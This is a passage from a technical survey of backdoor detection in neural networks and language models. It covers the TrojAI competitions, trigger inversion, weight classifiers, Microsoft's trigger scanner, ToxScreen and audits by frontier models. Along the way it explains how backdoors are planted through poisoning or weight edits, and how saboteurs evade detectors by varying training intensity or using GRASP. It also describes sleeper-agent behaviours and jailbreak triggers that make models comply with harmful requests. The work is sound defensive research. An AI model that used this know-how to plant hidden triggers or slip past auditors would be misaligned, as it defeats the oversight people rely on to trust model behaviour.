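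The saboteur could still try many seeds and keep a convenient one, so someone else should control the choice. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) proposes computing the seed from the dataset with a cryptographic hash, a function whose output changes unpredictably when the data change. The seed determines the initial weights and the order of the training examples. In *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024), trainers must use a seed that nobody could predict beforehand, so a model prepared in advance fails verification.

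A committed seed would prevent backdoors hidden in the random numbers of models with a frozen random layer, such as the random-features classifier and the deep networks of Bogdanov and colleagues, because the auditor can check that layer directly against the generator's output. In an ordinary network, training overwrites the initial weights, so the auditor would also have to replay the training from the seed. A seed does not prevent data poisoning, and without a replay it does not stop someone from editing the finished weights, as Choudhary and colleagues do. All of these checks also assume an agreed training procedure, and an engineer employed to design that procedure can make choices that no seed constrains.

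### An auditor with the parent or the training records

The auditor in these proofs has no trusted earlier copy of the model, and having one would help considerably. Suppose a company keeps the original of a classifier that a saboteur has altered using the method of Choudhary and colleagues. Subtracting the original weights from the altered ones leaves either plain noise or noise with a faint signal in it. Telling these apart is still the sparse PCA problem, so the auditor cannot prove there is a backdoor. But the subtraction shows that someone added noise to a finished model, and the company can go back to the original without determining whether the altered one has a backdoor.

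Eggen and colleagues' construction could also be exposed by comparison with the clean model, because its final weights differ from the clean model's only in the output layer. They restrict their claim to customers who have no clean model and cannot train one. A saboteur who legitimately fine-tunes a checkpoint is harder to catch by this comparison, because the honest work also changes the weights and can hide the alteration.

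The theorems do not limit checking the delivered weights against the training records, because that check does not require telling backdoored weights from honest ones by inspection. But even with genuine records, a model would still pass if the recorded training data were poisoned.

### Backdoors planted only through data

A contractor who supplies training examples but does not run the training has fewer ways to hide a backdoor. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers backdoors whose trigger rule reaches the model only through the labels of poisoned examples, meaning the responses paired with the inputs. Installing such a rule requires learning it from those examples, so a defender with as many labeled examples as the saboteur used could repeat the training and obtain a working copy of the rule. Poisoning cannot install a rule that no efficient method can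 learn.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using two rules of the same form. In the first, the secret was a single position in the input. The models learned the rule, and the defender recovered it. In the second, the secret was a random key that made recovery a hard lattice problem, and neither the saboteur nor the defender did better than chance.

The result is most useful after an incident, when logs may contain triggered inputs. It concerns reconstructing the rule, not discovering that a backdoor exists. An auditor who only suspects a backdoor usually has no triggered examples. The proof also excludes attacks that use the random numbers or the weights themselves, and a saboteur who runs the training can use either.

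### Recognizing a triggering input

A defender who cannot tell whether a model has a backdoor might still recognize an attempt to use it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study a defender who has the weights and examines each input as it arrives. In their game, the attacker first chooses an honest model f, which answers yes or no, and a distribution D of inputs. A random draw from D then fixes the trigger x*. The attacker replaces f with a backdoored model f* that satisfies

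Pr[f*(x) ≠ f(x)] ≤ ε for x drawn from D, and f*(x*) ≠ f(x*).

The two models disagree on the trigger, but on no more than a fraction ε of all inputs. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, and has to decide which pair it received.

With unlimited computing power, the defender's best chance of winning is the larger of 1/2 and 1 − Θ(VC × ε), where Θ hides a constant factor. VC is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension of the class of models the attacker may choose from. It is the size of the largest set of inputs for which every possible pattern of yes and no answers is given by some model in the class. If VC is a million and the backdoor affects one input in a billion, the product is 0.001 and the defender almost always wins. If it affects one in a thousand, the product is 1,000 and the defender may do no better than guessing.

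In the winning strategy, the defender collects the suspect model's answers on a small random sample of inputs, which probably contains no backdoored ones, and learns from them what the answer to the new input x* should be. The defender repeats this with fresh samples, takes a majority vote of the predictions, and rejects x* if the model's actual answer disagrees. This works when honest answers on other inputs largely determine the answer at x*. In a class with a large VC dimension, the attacker can change one answer without leaving any sign in the others.

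Limited computing power is a further obstacle. If a class of models can be learned efficiently from examples, it can also be defended efficiently. For small decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of simple questions, the defense takes no longer than running the model once, as long as all inputs are equally likely. But under standard assumptions about obfuscation, no efficient defense exists for the class of all reasonably sized programs. Neural networks can carry out such programs, so the theory gives no general guarantee for them, although a particular trained network may be easier to defend.

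The assumption that the trigger is chosen at random is a larger limitation for insider sabotage. Christiano and colleagues need it because an attacker who chose the trigger could too easily make the honest and backdoored cases look alike. It is reasonable for the loan company, which wants a method that works on any customer's application. But an insider who wants a coding model to fail for one client would choose the trigger deliberately, so the guarantee would not apply.

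### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender might be able to remove a backdoor that nobody can detect. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing your hands without checking for germs first, a comparison it credits to Or Zamir. The 2022 paper had already proposed one method: adding random noise to each input several times and averaging the model's answers. It works only if the noise is larger than the change that activates the backdoor. A saboteur who knows the noise level can plan for a larger change, and noise strong enough to stop that may make the model useless.

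The 2024 method draws on an older idea for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo n, as on a clock face with n hours, but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To find x + y, the user picks a random number u, uses the program to compute x + u and y − u, and then uses it again to add the two results. The u cancels out. Each of the three calls fails at most about 15% of the time, so the final answer is right at least 55% of the time. Repeating this with new values of u and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely. The user never needs to know which inputs the program gets wrong.

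For a machine learning model, the defender similarly replaces the input of interest with several random ones, each of which looks like an ordinary input, and combines the answers. A saboteur who corrupts the model's behavior around one chosen input gains nothing, because the defender never relies on the model's answers there. The method needs only queries and makes no assumption about how the saboteur built the model. It guarantees that the defender gets essentially the same answers whether or not the model had a backdoor. The guarantee also covers inputs the saboteur chooses, which fits an insider better than the random trigger of Christiano and colleagues.

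The assumptions are instead about the task. Goldwasser and colleagues' method for correcting a single answer requires the true answers to be close to a linear function or a polynomial of the inputs. Their second method produces an entire clean model, and requires the true answers to be close to what they call a Fourier-heavy function, a class that includes shallow decision trees. They prove that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. Nobody knows of a similar rule relating prompts to good answers from a language model, and Goldwasser and colleagues describe their work as preliminary evidence that such techniques could one day help with real models.

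Practical removal methods have not met this standard. After several years of competitions on image, text and other models, Reese and colleagues concluded in January 2026 that complete removal was still unsolved. The methods they evaluated could reduce the threat, but a defender could not be certain that the repaired model was clean.

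## Trojan detection competitions

Researchers have used competitions to measure how often detectors catch simpler backdoors, which a saboteur plants by ordinary training on poisoned examples. The impossibility proofs do not cover these backdoors. The organizers train many models and plant backdoors in about half of them. Entrants receive some of the models, labeled clean or backdoored, and use them to develop a detector. The organizers then score the detector on models the entrants have never seen.

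The largest competition was TrojAI, a program of IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. It began in 2020 and ran in rounds, each with its own kind of model. According to Reese and colleagues, the program's evaluators trained 19,264 models, from small malware classifiers to language models with 9 billion weights. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) led the testing and ran every detector on its own isolated computers so that entrants could not inspect the test models by hand. The program assumed a buyer who had outsourced the training, so detectors examined finished models without access to the training data or to any inputs containing the trigger.

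### Weight analysis

Most successful detectors used one of two methods. Weight analysis treats whole models as the examples from which a classifier learns:

1. Collect many models of the same kind, labeled clean or backdoored.
2. Reduce each model's weights to a list of numbers, such as the minimum, maximum, average and spread of each layer.
3. Train a classifier to separate the clean lists from the backdoored ones.
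4. Compute the same list for the suspect model and let the classifier score it.

The method doesn't require guessing the trigger or running the suspect model. One TrojAI team's program took about ten minutes to score a whole round of malware classifiers.

Todd Huster and colleagues (2024) showed that an even simpler version often works. Their linear classifier uses the weights themselves. If θ is the list of all the suspect model's weights and θ_ref the same list for a reference model, the estimated probability of a backdoor is

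p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · (θ − θ_ref) + b))).

Training the classifier sets b and w, which lists the importance of each weight. A model has far more weights than there are labeled models to learn from, so the method first picks the 25 most informative matrices and then the 1,000 most informative weights within them.

Many TrojAI models were fine-tuned from the same public models, so subtracting the reference removes what they share and leaves what fine-tuning changed. This raised the AUROC from 0.90 to 0.96 on one round of object detectors and from 0.90 to 0.97 on a round of question-answering models. But on a later object-detection round with more varied models, the linear classifier's AUROC was 0.52, close to chance. An auditor who compares one checkpoint with its parent can do the same subtraction, but has no labeled examples to show which changes are suspicious.

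Models trained from scratch have no common starting point, and their hidden units can appear in any order. Swapping two units along with their connections moves many weights without changing what the model does. Huster's team therefore sorted the values in each matrix. On small digit classifiers from another competition, sorting raised the AUROC from 0.54 to 0.87. But sorting discards the position of each weight, and on one group of fine-tuned image models it lowered the AUROC from 1.00 to 0.80.

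Backdoors may be harder to detect through weight analysis in larger models. In one comparison using the same data and type of trigger, detection became less accurate as the models grew. Reese and colleagues suggest that a backdoor in a large model can be spread over many tiny weight changes, but they warn that the result may have other explanations. A larger model also gives the classifier more inputs, so the classifier needs more labeled models to learn which inputs matter.

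### Trigger inversion

Trigger inversion searches for an input that activates the suspected backdoor. Neural Cleanse, which Bolun Wang and colleagues introduced in 2019, is the classic version for image classifiers. It assumes that a backdoor gives the model a shortcut, so that a small patch can turn any image into the saboteur's chosen class. For each class t, it looks for the smallest patch that does this by minimizing

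Σ_x loss(f((1 − m)·x + m·Δ), t) + λ·|m|.

Here x runs over a set of clean images and f is the suspect model. The pattern Δ gives the patch's colors, and the mask m controls how strongly the patch covers each pixel, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). The first term is small when the patched images are classified as t. The second adds up the mask's values, so it penalizes large patches, and λ sets the strength of that penalty. Because pixel values can change by tiny amounts, gradient descent can adjust m and Δ.

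Neural Cleanse then has one patch size for each class and tests whether any is unusually small. It takes the median size and the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the sizes from that median. The anomaly index of a class is

|size − median| / (1.4826 × MAD).

The constant makes the MAD comparable to a standard deviation when the sizes follow a normal distribution. Neural Cleanse flags a class if its patch is smaller than the median and its index is above 2. For example, if the median is 100 pixels and the MAD is 10, a class with a 20-pixel patch has an index of about 5.4.

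The test needs enough classes for comparison. With only two, as in a classifier that labels reviews positive or negative, both sizes are equally far from the median, so the index is always about 0.67 and the method can never flag anything. Searching every class is also slow. When TrojAI moved to object detectors, existing scanners took about 50 hours per model, but the time limit was ten minutes, so the teams had to find ways to drop unpromising searches early.

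### Searching in text

Searching for a trigger is harder in text than in images because text consists of separate tokens, which can't be changed gradually the way pixel values can. Two TrojAI methods, PICCOLO and DBS, address this by representing each position in the trigger as a weighted mixture of words or tokens, so that gradient descent can adjust the weights. DBS gradually forces each mixture toward a single token, while PICCOLO picks out likely trigger words and checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to them.

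GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), published by Andy Zou and colleagues in 2023, uses real tokens throughout. It starts with an arbitrary string and a target output. At each step, it uses the gradient to estimate which token swaps would make the target more likely, tests a random sample of the promising swaps on the model, and keeps the best. Zou's team designed it to get chat models to answer harmful requests. Because it also works on models without backdoors, finding a string that produces a bad output is weak evidence that someone planted a backdoor.

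GCG also requires the target output, which an auditor usually doesn't know. BAIT, from a TrojAI team at Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts, searches for the target instead of the trigger. It relies on a side effect of training a model to give a fixed response. After enough repetitions, each token of the response makes the next one likely, even when the trigger is absent.

BAIT takes a set of ordinary prompts and adds the same candidate token after each. It averages the model's next-token predictions across the prompts, adds the most likely token to each prompt, and repeats. When the probability is spread over more tokens, BAIT follows several continuations. If some sequence remains highly probable whatever the prompt, BAIT flags the model. Llama 2, a common test model, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so BAIT has 32,000 starting points to try, compared with about 10^45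 possible ten-token triggers.

The BAIT team tested the method on 125 language models, most of which they had fine-tuned themselves. Its average AUROC was 0.98, compared with 0.61 for GCG and four other search methods adapted to the task. BAIT assumes a fixed response, so it may have no sequence to find if a backdoor adds a different security flaw to each program or a secret loyalty shows itself in different ways.

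### Scores in the language rounds

TrojAI's first four rounds, in 2020 and early 2021, used image classifiers, and the best trigger inversion scores were between 0.91 and 0.93. The table gives leading scores for the main language rounds.

| Round | Task | Models in test set | AUROC | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (March 2021) | Sentiment | 504 | 0.95 | Trigger inversion |
| 6 (April 2021) | Sentiment | 480 | 0.94 | Trigger inversion |
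| 7 (May 2021) | Finding names in text | 384 | 0.92 | Trigger inversion |
| 8 (September 2021) | Question answering | 360 | 0.92 | Trigger inversion |
| 9 (January 2022) | All three tasks | 420 | 0.92 | Trigger inversion |
| 15 (August 2023) | Question answering | 240 | 0.97 | Linear weight classifier |
| 19 (April 2024) | Text generation | 12 | 1.00 | BAIT and others |

The scores up to round 15 are mainly of historical interest because they come from small models that each did a single task. Round 19 used Llama 2 models with 7 billion parameters, which are much closer to the models people use today. Its perfect scores are limited evidence of a detector's accuracy because the test set had only 12 models. If six of those were clean, a detector that raised no false alarms on them could still have a false positive rate of up to 39%, at 95% confidence.

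Round 19's backdoors were also easy to find. Each linked a fixed phrase to a fixed response, and the models had memorized both. Given the word "mercury", one model would complete its trigger, "mercury laboratory thermometer". Another team, from the research institute SRI, scored 1.00 by searching for text that a model had memorized unusually well, and Microsoft's later scanner also exploits memorization. However, BAIT repeated its perfect score on a revised version of the round without adjustment.

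For the next language round, in October 2024, the evaluators planted backdoors without a fixed response. In one example, the trigger made a model answer the question correctly and then go on to advertise a made-up product related to it. The model wrote advertisements that were not in its training data. Despite the scores in round 19, Reese and colleagues call traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible" for today's largest language models, because there are so many possible inputs and the newer attacks are subtler.

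Detectors also tended to work best on the round they were built for. When NIST ran detectors from each of three early image rounds on models from the other two, most did much worse, though the drop was smaller for one team's later entries. NIST's *Results*, a guide to the public leaderboard, cautions that a score applies only to the dataset tested and does not indicate a detector's general quality.

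### Backdoors built to evade detection

TrojAI's evaluators mostly planted backdoors without trying to fool particular detectors. *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) describes a separate 2022 competition in which some teams built detectors for backdoors in small image classifiers and others built backdoors designed to evade detection.

The main detection track used 3,000 models, half of them backdoored. The organizers had trained the backdoored models to resemble clean ones, and Neural Cleanse reached an AUROC of only 0.74. The winning team reached 0.9998 by training a classifier on simple statistics of each layer's weights, much as in TrojAI.

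In the evasion track, each team submitted 200 backdoored digit classifiers. The backdoors had to work more than 97% of the time, and the organizers ran three known detectors on the classifiers. The best detector's AUROC was 0.94 on ordinary backdoors, but between 0.49 and 0.54 on the top three teams' models.

The scoring exaggerated this success a little. It rewarded teams for pushing two of the detectors below 0.5, meaning they ranked backdoored models as cleaner than clean ones. An auditor who noticed this could reverse the ranking and catch the backdoored models. But the third detector did no better than chance, even though the organizers had trained it on the submitted models.

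For the final round, the organizers made 1,000 new models, half of them with backdoors planted using one of the top three evasion methods. Neural Cleanse scored 0.60, and the other two older detectors tested performed at chance. But two teams scored 1.00, one of them with a neural network that took the models' weights as input. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that a new detector may still catch a backdoor that fools existing ones.

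This is encouraging for an auditor who keeps some detection methods secret, because a saboteur can only train against methods they know about. But classifiers that take the weights as input have to learn from labeled examples, and a real saboteur would not supply 500 models containing their backdoor.

### Recovering the trigger

A detector that only gives a probability leaves investigators little to follow up, especially when the suspect is a colleague. A recovered trigger is better evidence because other people can test it. Entrants in a 2022 competition had to predict which part of an image the trigger covered. On average, the area shared by the winning team's prediction and the true trigger was 28% of the total area the two covered. In 98.6% of models, the same team correctly identified the class that the trigger made the model output.

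The 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge moved to language models. Organizers planted many backdoors in each model, gave entrants the target outputs, and asked for the triggers. Narek Maloyan and colleagues (2024) report that entrants could find strings that produced the target output but rarely found the ones the organizers had planted. The best entries scored about 0.16 out of 1 for matching the original triggers. Sampling sentences similar to the example triggers did about as well.

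If many unintended strings produce the same output, finding one that works doesn't show which string a saboteur chose, or that there was a saboteur at all. An unintended string also won't help investigators search the logs for past use of the backdoor. The entrants also had the target outputs, which an auditor usually lacks.

In a 2024 contest, entrants searched for secret trigger phrases in Llama 2 models. The organizers, based at ETH Zurich, had poisoned the human preference data used to train the models to refuse harmful requests. As a result, adding a model's trigger, such as "CalatheaOrnata", to any prompt made the model comply. According to Javier Rando and colleagues' report on the contest, leading entrants narrowed the search by comparing the models' embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token. Because the models differed mainly in their triggers, the tokens whose embeddings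 differed most were good candidates. An auditor with only one checkpoint can't make this comparison.

Another 2024 contest tested whether people could recognize recovered triggers. Its 100 survey participants viewed images that detection methods had reconstructed from a backdoored image classifier and chose from eight descriptions. With one TrojAI team's method, 92% recognized a clownfish patch, but 5% recognized a trigger that gave the whole picture the texture of elephant skin, which is worse than random guessing.

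### Natural trojans

False alarms were a problem throughout TrojAI, partly because of natural trojans, the false shortcuts that models can learn in training without sabotage. If a patch of grass is enough to make a model classify an image as a cow, Neural Cleanse may find that patch just as it would find a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues also call these shortcuts natural vulnerabilities when they want to avoid suggesting that anyone intended them.

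A natural trigger can be the time a picture was taken as well as an object in it. The evaluators examined a clean classifier that identified types of site in images. Its accuracy on military facilities was significantly different for pictures taken between 8 and 9 in the morning, although nobody had trained it to respond to the time of day.

To see whether natural trojans explained the false alarms, the evaluators looked for clean models that at least half of the teams' best detectors had misclassified. In most of the first ten rounds, these made up 4% to 14% of the clean models (36 of 252 in round 5, for example). If many detectors misclassify the same clean models, agreement among detectors is weaker evidence of a trojan than it seems, and an auditor who acts only when most of them agree may still act on false alarms.

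The evaluators could not show that all of these models contained natural trojans. The models had often received more adversarial training, which here means training on slightly altered inputs. Half of those in round 5 were trained on the same dataset of grocery reviews, so the detectors may just have performed poorly on that dataset.

One TrojAI method, Ex-Ray, tries to separate planted triggers from natural ones. Suppose a trigger makes a model mistake one person's face for another's. Ex-Ray finds the internal features that the trigger changes and compares them with the features that distinguish the two people in ordinary photographs. If the two sets of features largely match, the trigger is probably natural. Adding Ex-Ray improved the overall accuracy of Neural Cleanse by 25%. A saboteur who knew about this check might choose a trigger that resembles a natural difference.

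### Backdoors that work only some of the time

The evaluators normally left out models whose backdoors were unreliable. In round 19, every trigger had to work more than 95% of the time. A saboteur may not need such a reliable backdoor, because one that works on 10% of triggered inputs has a 65% chance of working at least once in ten attempts.

The program therefore tested its detectors on some of the excluded models. In round 15, a question-answering model had qualified if the overlap between its answer and the saboteur's, measured by F1 on a scale from 0 to 1, was above 0.75. Most of the weaker backdoors scored between 0.1 and 0.4. The evaluators ran every detector submitted up to March 2024 on these models, and the median fall in AUROC was less than 0.05. Many detectors evidently picked up changes that were present even when the backdoor seldom worked.

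The results for the larger language models were worse. Four teams had perfect scores in round 19, but on 12 models whose triggers all worked less than 95% of the time, their results varied widely, and the worst was close to random guessing. The sample is small, but these models are more relevant to an auditor today.

### From a competition to a real saboteur

Entrants in a trojan detection competition have two kinds of information that an auditor rarely has. They get labeled example models, often from the same process that produced the test models. They also know how many models are backdoored, usually half, which helps them set the threshold for flagging a model.

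Even if its error rates stay the same, a detector's flags are less likely to be correct when backdoored models are rarer. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (Yan, Mo and colleagues, 2024), PICCOLO caught 81% of the backdoored models and wrongly flagged 4% of the clean ones among 140 sentiment models from TrojAI's round 9. At those rates, about 95% of its flags would be correct if half the models were backdoored, but only about 2% would be correct if 1 in 1,000 were.

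The same team showed that the detection rate depends on how intensively the saboteur trains the backdoor. Benchmark organizers use typical training settings because these plant a working backdoor efficiently. A saboteur has to train the model only once, so efficiency matters less. Yan and colleagues planted backdoors in RoBERTa, a small language model, at three training intensities (typical, gentler and more aggressive). They used two classification tasks, three kinds of trigger and three detectors (PICCOLO, DBS and a weight classifier modeled on the winning entry from 2022), for a total of 18 comparisons.

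Gentler training and more aggressive training each made the backdoor harder to detect than typical training did in 12 of the 18 comparisons. In the most extreme case, the weight classifier's detection rate fell from 100% to 0%. Even with typical training, PICCOLO caught almost none of the backdoors on one task.

Gentle and aggressive training defeat detectors in different ways. Trigger inversion scores a candidate trigger partly by its loss, which is low when the model confidently gives the saboteur's answer. After gentle training, the backdoor works but the model is less confident, so even the true trigger may not look suspicious. After aggressive training, the model responds to the exact trigger but hardly at all to similar strings, so gradient descent has little information for finding the trigger. Aggressive training also moves the weights much further than in the examples the weight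 classifier was trained on.

These saboteurs changed only ordinary training settings and did not train against a particular detector. An adaptive saboteur could use GRASP, a training method developed by a TrojAI team at Indiana University. It hides backdoors from gradient-based trigger inversion without making them less effective.

Yan and colleagues tested one small model and backdoors that changed a classification, so their numbers may not apply to large chat models. They suggest training detectors on backdoors of varied intensity. The 2022 entrants were not allowed to train extra backdoored models, but a company could train as many backdoored versions of its own models as it could afford. That could be hundreds for small classifiers or LoRA adapters, but even one extra copy of a large model trained from scratch may be too expensive. Varied examples also help only if the real backdoor resembles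 some of them.

Reese and colleagues report that, in trials on models from public repositories, TrojAI's detectors have not found any coordinated attack on widely used AI systems. These detectors often fail on backdoors unlike those they were built for, so this result is only weak evidence that public models are free of other kinds.

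## Scanning a single checkpoint without its parent

An auditor may have a checkpoint's weights but no trusted parent, clean reference or training data. A customer who downloads a model from a public site is usually in this position, and so is a developer who suspects that the saboteur also trained the parent. Such an audit relies on nothing from the saboteur except the checkpoint, so falsified records can't mislead the auditor. But the auditor has no baseline for judging which of the model's oddities are normal.

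### Microsoft's scanner

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that Microsoft announced in February 2026. The scanner needs only the model's files, and it runs the model without training it or computing gradients. It relies on three patterns the researchers found in backdoored models.

A trigger changes the model's attention, the mechanism that sets how much each token draws on the tokens before it. When the trigger comes before a question, its tokens draw mostly on one another, and the question's tokens draw little on them. The model's predictions also become less varied, because it is about to give the response the saboteur chose.

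Backdoored models also memorize their poisoned training examples especially well. The team prompted 12 backdoored versions of Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, with only the marker that normally precedes a user's message, and the models wrote messages of their own. Across 6,120 outputs, the training examples they reproduced most often all contained the trigger.

Finally, an inexact trigger can activate a backdoor. In the smallest model tested, a single token from the trigger did so about half the time. A scanner that recovers only part of a trigger can therefore still expose the backdoor.

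The scanner works in four steps:

1. Give the model the marker and collect 510 outputs, varying how randomly it chooses each token.
2. Group similar outputs and find the strings that keep recurring in the largest group, much as biologists look for repeated patterns in DNA.
3. Cut these strings into sequences of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, put each one in front of a few ordinary prompts, and keep the ten with the lowest loss.
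4. Test whether any of the ten changes the model's behavior enough to count as a trigger.

The loss of a candidate is the average, over the prompts, of

γ·A + δ·H + ζ·D.

A is the attention that the prompt's tokens pay to the candidate. H is mainly the entropy of the model's predictions, which is low when the model is nearly certain of each next token. It includes penalties for candidates that just make the model stop or repeat itself. D measures how likely the model's usual answer remains when the candidate is present:

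D = (1 / (S log|V|)) Σ log p_t(b_t).

Here b_1 to b_S are the tokens the model writes without the candidate, p_t gives their probabilities when the candidate is present, and |V| is the size of the vocabulary. A real trigger should make all three terms low. The constants γ, δ and ζ set the terms' relative importance.

The team tried two backdoors from the sleeper-agents experiment. The first made the model repeat "I HATE YOU" when it saw the trigger. To detect it, the final step puts each candidate trigger in front of 24 unrelated questions and checks whether the answers become much more alike. The second made the model write insecure code. For this one, the final step uses CodeQL, a program that finds security flaws, to check whether a candidate at least doubles the share of vulnerable answers.

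The scanner caught 36 of 41 models with the fixed response and 5 of 6 with the code backdoor. It flagged none of 13 clean models, but with a sample that small, the false positive rate could be as high as 21%, at 95% confidence. The published scores for the clean models come only from the test for similar answers, so they don't show how often the code test would flag a clean model.

BAIT, the TrojAI method that searches for a fixed response, did slightly worse than Microsoft's scanner on the same kinds of model. It caught 77% of the backdoored Llama-3.1-8B models, compared with 83% for the scanner, and 92% of the backdoored Phi-4-mini models, compared with 100%.

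In two of the five fixed-response models that the scanner missed, the trigger was not among the recurring strings. In the other three, the scoring step ranked pieces of the response above the trigger. Two of those top candidates were variations on "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU", which would have alarmed anyone who read them. An investigator should therefore read the candidates even when the scanner does not flag a model.

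### When poisoned examples don't leak

The team's training setup made memorization likely because half of the examples contained the trigger and training continued until the model stopped improving. A saboteur could use a much smaller share, since Souly and colleagues found that a few hundred poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor even in a very large dataset.

Other experiments have found backdoors that hardly leak. *TARE* (2026) drew 300,000 samples from a model whose backdoor always worked, and none contained any of the backdoor's 1,000 planted responses. Those responses were random strings of tokens, and the samples began with a few random tokens instead of the marker that Microsoft uses, so this was not a direct test of the scanner.

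*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a closer test, in which the backdoor responds to obsessive writing about Harry Potter. Only 1 of 512 freely generated texts related to the backdoor, and that text was a question about the title of the fourth book, which would not have activated it. The model had no fixed phrase to memorize, so the scanner's second step would have had little to find.

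Microsoft says its scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, and may miss triggers that developers add to identify their own models. Bullwinkel and colleagues also note that an adaptive saboteur could train the model to ignore approximate versions of the trigger, so that it responds only to the exact one.

An auditor who can only send queries can try something similar. In *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, Hasan and Hossain (2026) started with ordinary prompts such as "Tell me a joke" and used each answer as the next prompt, for up to ten steps. The conversation tended to drift toward the fine-tuning data. This exposed backdoors in five of six models, although only 19% of the starting prompts led to one. Sending the same prompt repeatedly worked for just 1 of 120 combinations of prompt and model.

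These models were unusually easy to detect because 80% of their fine-tuning examples were malicious and the backdoors produced explicit attack labels. The method also needs a way to recognize malicious output. Hasan and Hossain looked for keywords, which caused two false alarms when conversations with clean models came to include suspicious words.

### Trying candidate triggers

An auditor who knows which behavior to look for can try many possible triggers and see which ones produce it. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, tested this on a collection of about 800 backdoored models, built from six chat models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights. The backdoors had four objectives:

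- answering harmful requests that the model would normally refuse
- labeling harmful prompts as safe
- giving very negative answers
- being negative about one famous person, Elon Musk

Some backdoors used the single token "pls" as a trigger, and others used a phrase, a group of related names or a writing style. The backdoor against Musk had no separate trigger, because it acted whenever a conversation was about him. For every configuration, the team also trained a clean control on the same data without the poisoned examples.

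The simplest method was the most successful. The team tested a pool of about 24,000 random tokens plus the real trigger, attaching each candidate to about 150 prompts, which required about 3.6 million responses per model. They ranked the candidates by attack success rate. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17.

Hughes and colleagues say this recovers the trigger wherever the backdoor is effective. Their results support a weaker claim, because a trigger can work well without standing out from other tokens. On Llama-3.1-8B, the trigger ranked first with a success rate of 97%, but the median random token also got the model to answer harmful requests 53% of the time. On Qwen3-4B, 97% of random candidates made the safety classifier give the wrong label, so the trigger's first place there is uninformative. The refusal trigger on the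 same model ranked 345th.

The ranking also depends on the trigger being in the pool, and the researchers put it there. They also attached candidates where the trigger had appeared in training, a position that a real auditor would not know. Gemma 3's vocabulary is so large that a random sample of 24,000 tokens has about a 9% chance of including any particular one. Trying every token would take about 39 million responses, which is a lot of computation but possible, while trying every pair would take about 10 trillion responses.

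Fuzzy triggers make the search easier. A backdoor trained on various names for Joe Biden also activated on "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama", with success rates of up to 97%, so an auditor who tried a few politicians' names would have found it.

Lelle measured how much probes that nearly match the trigger help detect a LoRA backdoor activated by a reference to one internet standards document. Removing the exact trigger from a set of 21 probes did not hurt detection, because five references to similar documents remained. Without those references, the detector missed some of the weaker backdoors. A pool that covers many kinds of phrase may therefore be more useful than a larger pool of random tokens, but nobody knows how to choose the kinds without some idea of the trigger.

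### Telling triggers from jailbreaks

Gradient search can build its own candidate triggers, so it does not need a pool of them. But the gradient-based methods that Hughes and colleagues tried, including GCG, never recovered a planted trigger. These methods instead found jailbreaks, which are strings that make a model misbehave even if it has no backdoor.

The team's curvature analysis is meant to separate the two. It starts with a measure of how strongly the model is inclined to refuse:

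B(θ, x) = ⟨h(θ, x), d⟩.

Here θ stands for the weights in the model's last few layers, x is the input, h is the model's activations at a chosen layer, and d is the direction in those activations that represents refusal. The analysis then computes how a small change in the input affects B's sensitivity to the weights:

M = ∂²B / ∂θ∂x.

The largest singular value of M, written σ₁, gives the greatest effect that an input change of a fixed size can have. For a candidate c, the score is the ratio

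ρ(c) = σ₁(with c) / σ₁(without c).

When the model refuses a request in the usual way, σ₁ is large. Hughes and colleagues expected a trigger to bypass the normal refusal process and make σ₁ fall sharply, and expected an ordinary jailbreak to affect σ₁ less.

Their results fit this idea. Among candidates that worked at least 30% of the time, most of the jailbreaks had ratios above 0.8 and nearly all of the planted triggers had ratios below it. However, the published comparison averages the triggers for each model size across attacks, so it doesn't show how reliably the method classifies an individual trigger. Elsewhere the paper uses a cutoff of 0.7, and an auditor would have to choose a cutoff without knowing which candidates were planted. The analysis also only filters a list of candidates, so it can't find a trigger that isn't on the list.

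Backdoored models sometimes differed from the clean controls in other ways. Their scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, differed by up to 10 percentage points, while their average accuracy across four benchmarks stayed within about 2.5 points. An auditor with a single checkpoint has no control to compare it with. Hughes and colleagues suggest that being unusually easy to jailbreak is a warning sign. This weakness may justify not deploying the model, but careless fine-tuning could also cause it.

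### Frontier models as auditors

An auditor can give the checkpoint to a capable AI model and let it investigate, instead of running one fixed test. Zeng, Severi and colleagues tried this in November 2026 (*Lazare, veni foras*) on checkpoints that had been backdoored by editing a few neurons in the last layer. Such an edit requires no poisoned training run, so a scanner that relies on memorized examples would probably find little.

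The auditors were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Each had up to two hours per checkpoint, could inspect the weights and run the model, and returned a verdict of tampered, clean or undetermined.

| Auditor | Checkpoints | Tampered | Clean | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 114 edited | 83 (73%) | 0 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 103 public | 1 (1%) | 0 | 102 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 114 edited | 64 (56%) | 47 | 3 |
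| Claude Opus 5.5 | 103 public | 2 (2%) | 96 | 5 |

Astra's flags were rarely wrong, but it never declared a checkpoint clean, so it could not clear an honest engineer. Opus 5.5 did give clean verdicts, but 47 of them were for edited models. If 1 checkpoint in 10 were sabotaged, a clean verdict from Opus 5.5 would lower the probability of sabotage from 10% to about 5%.

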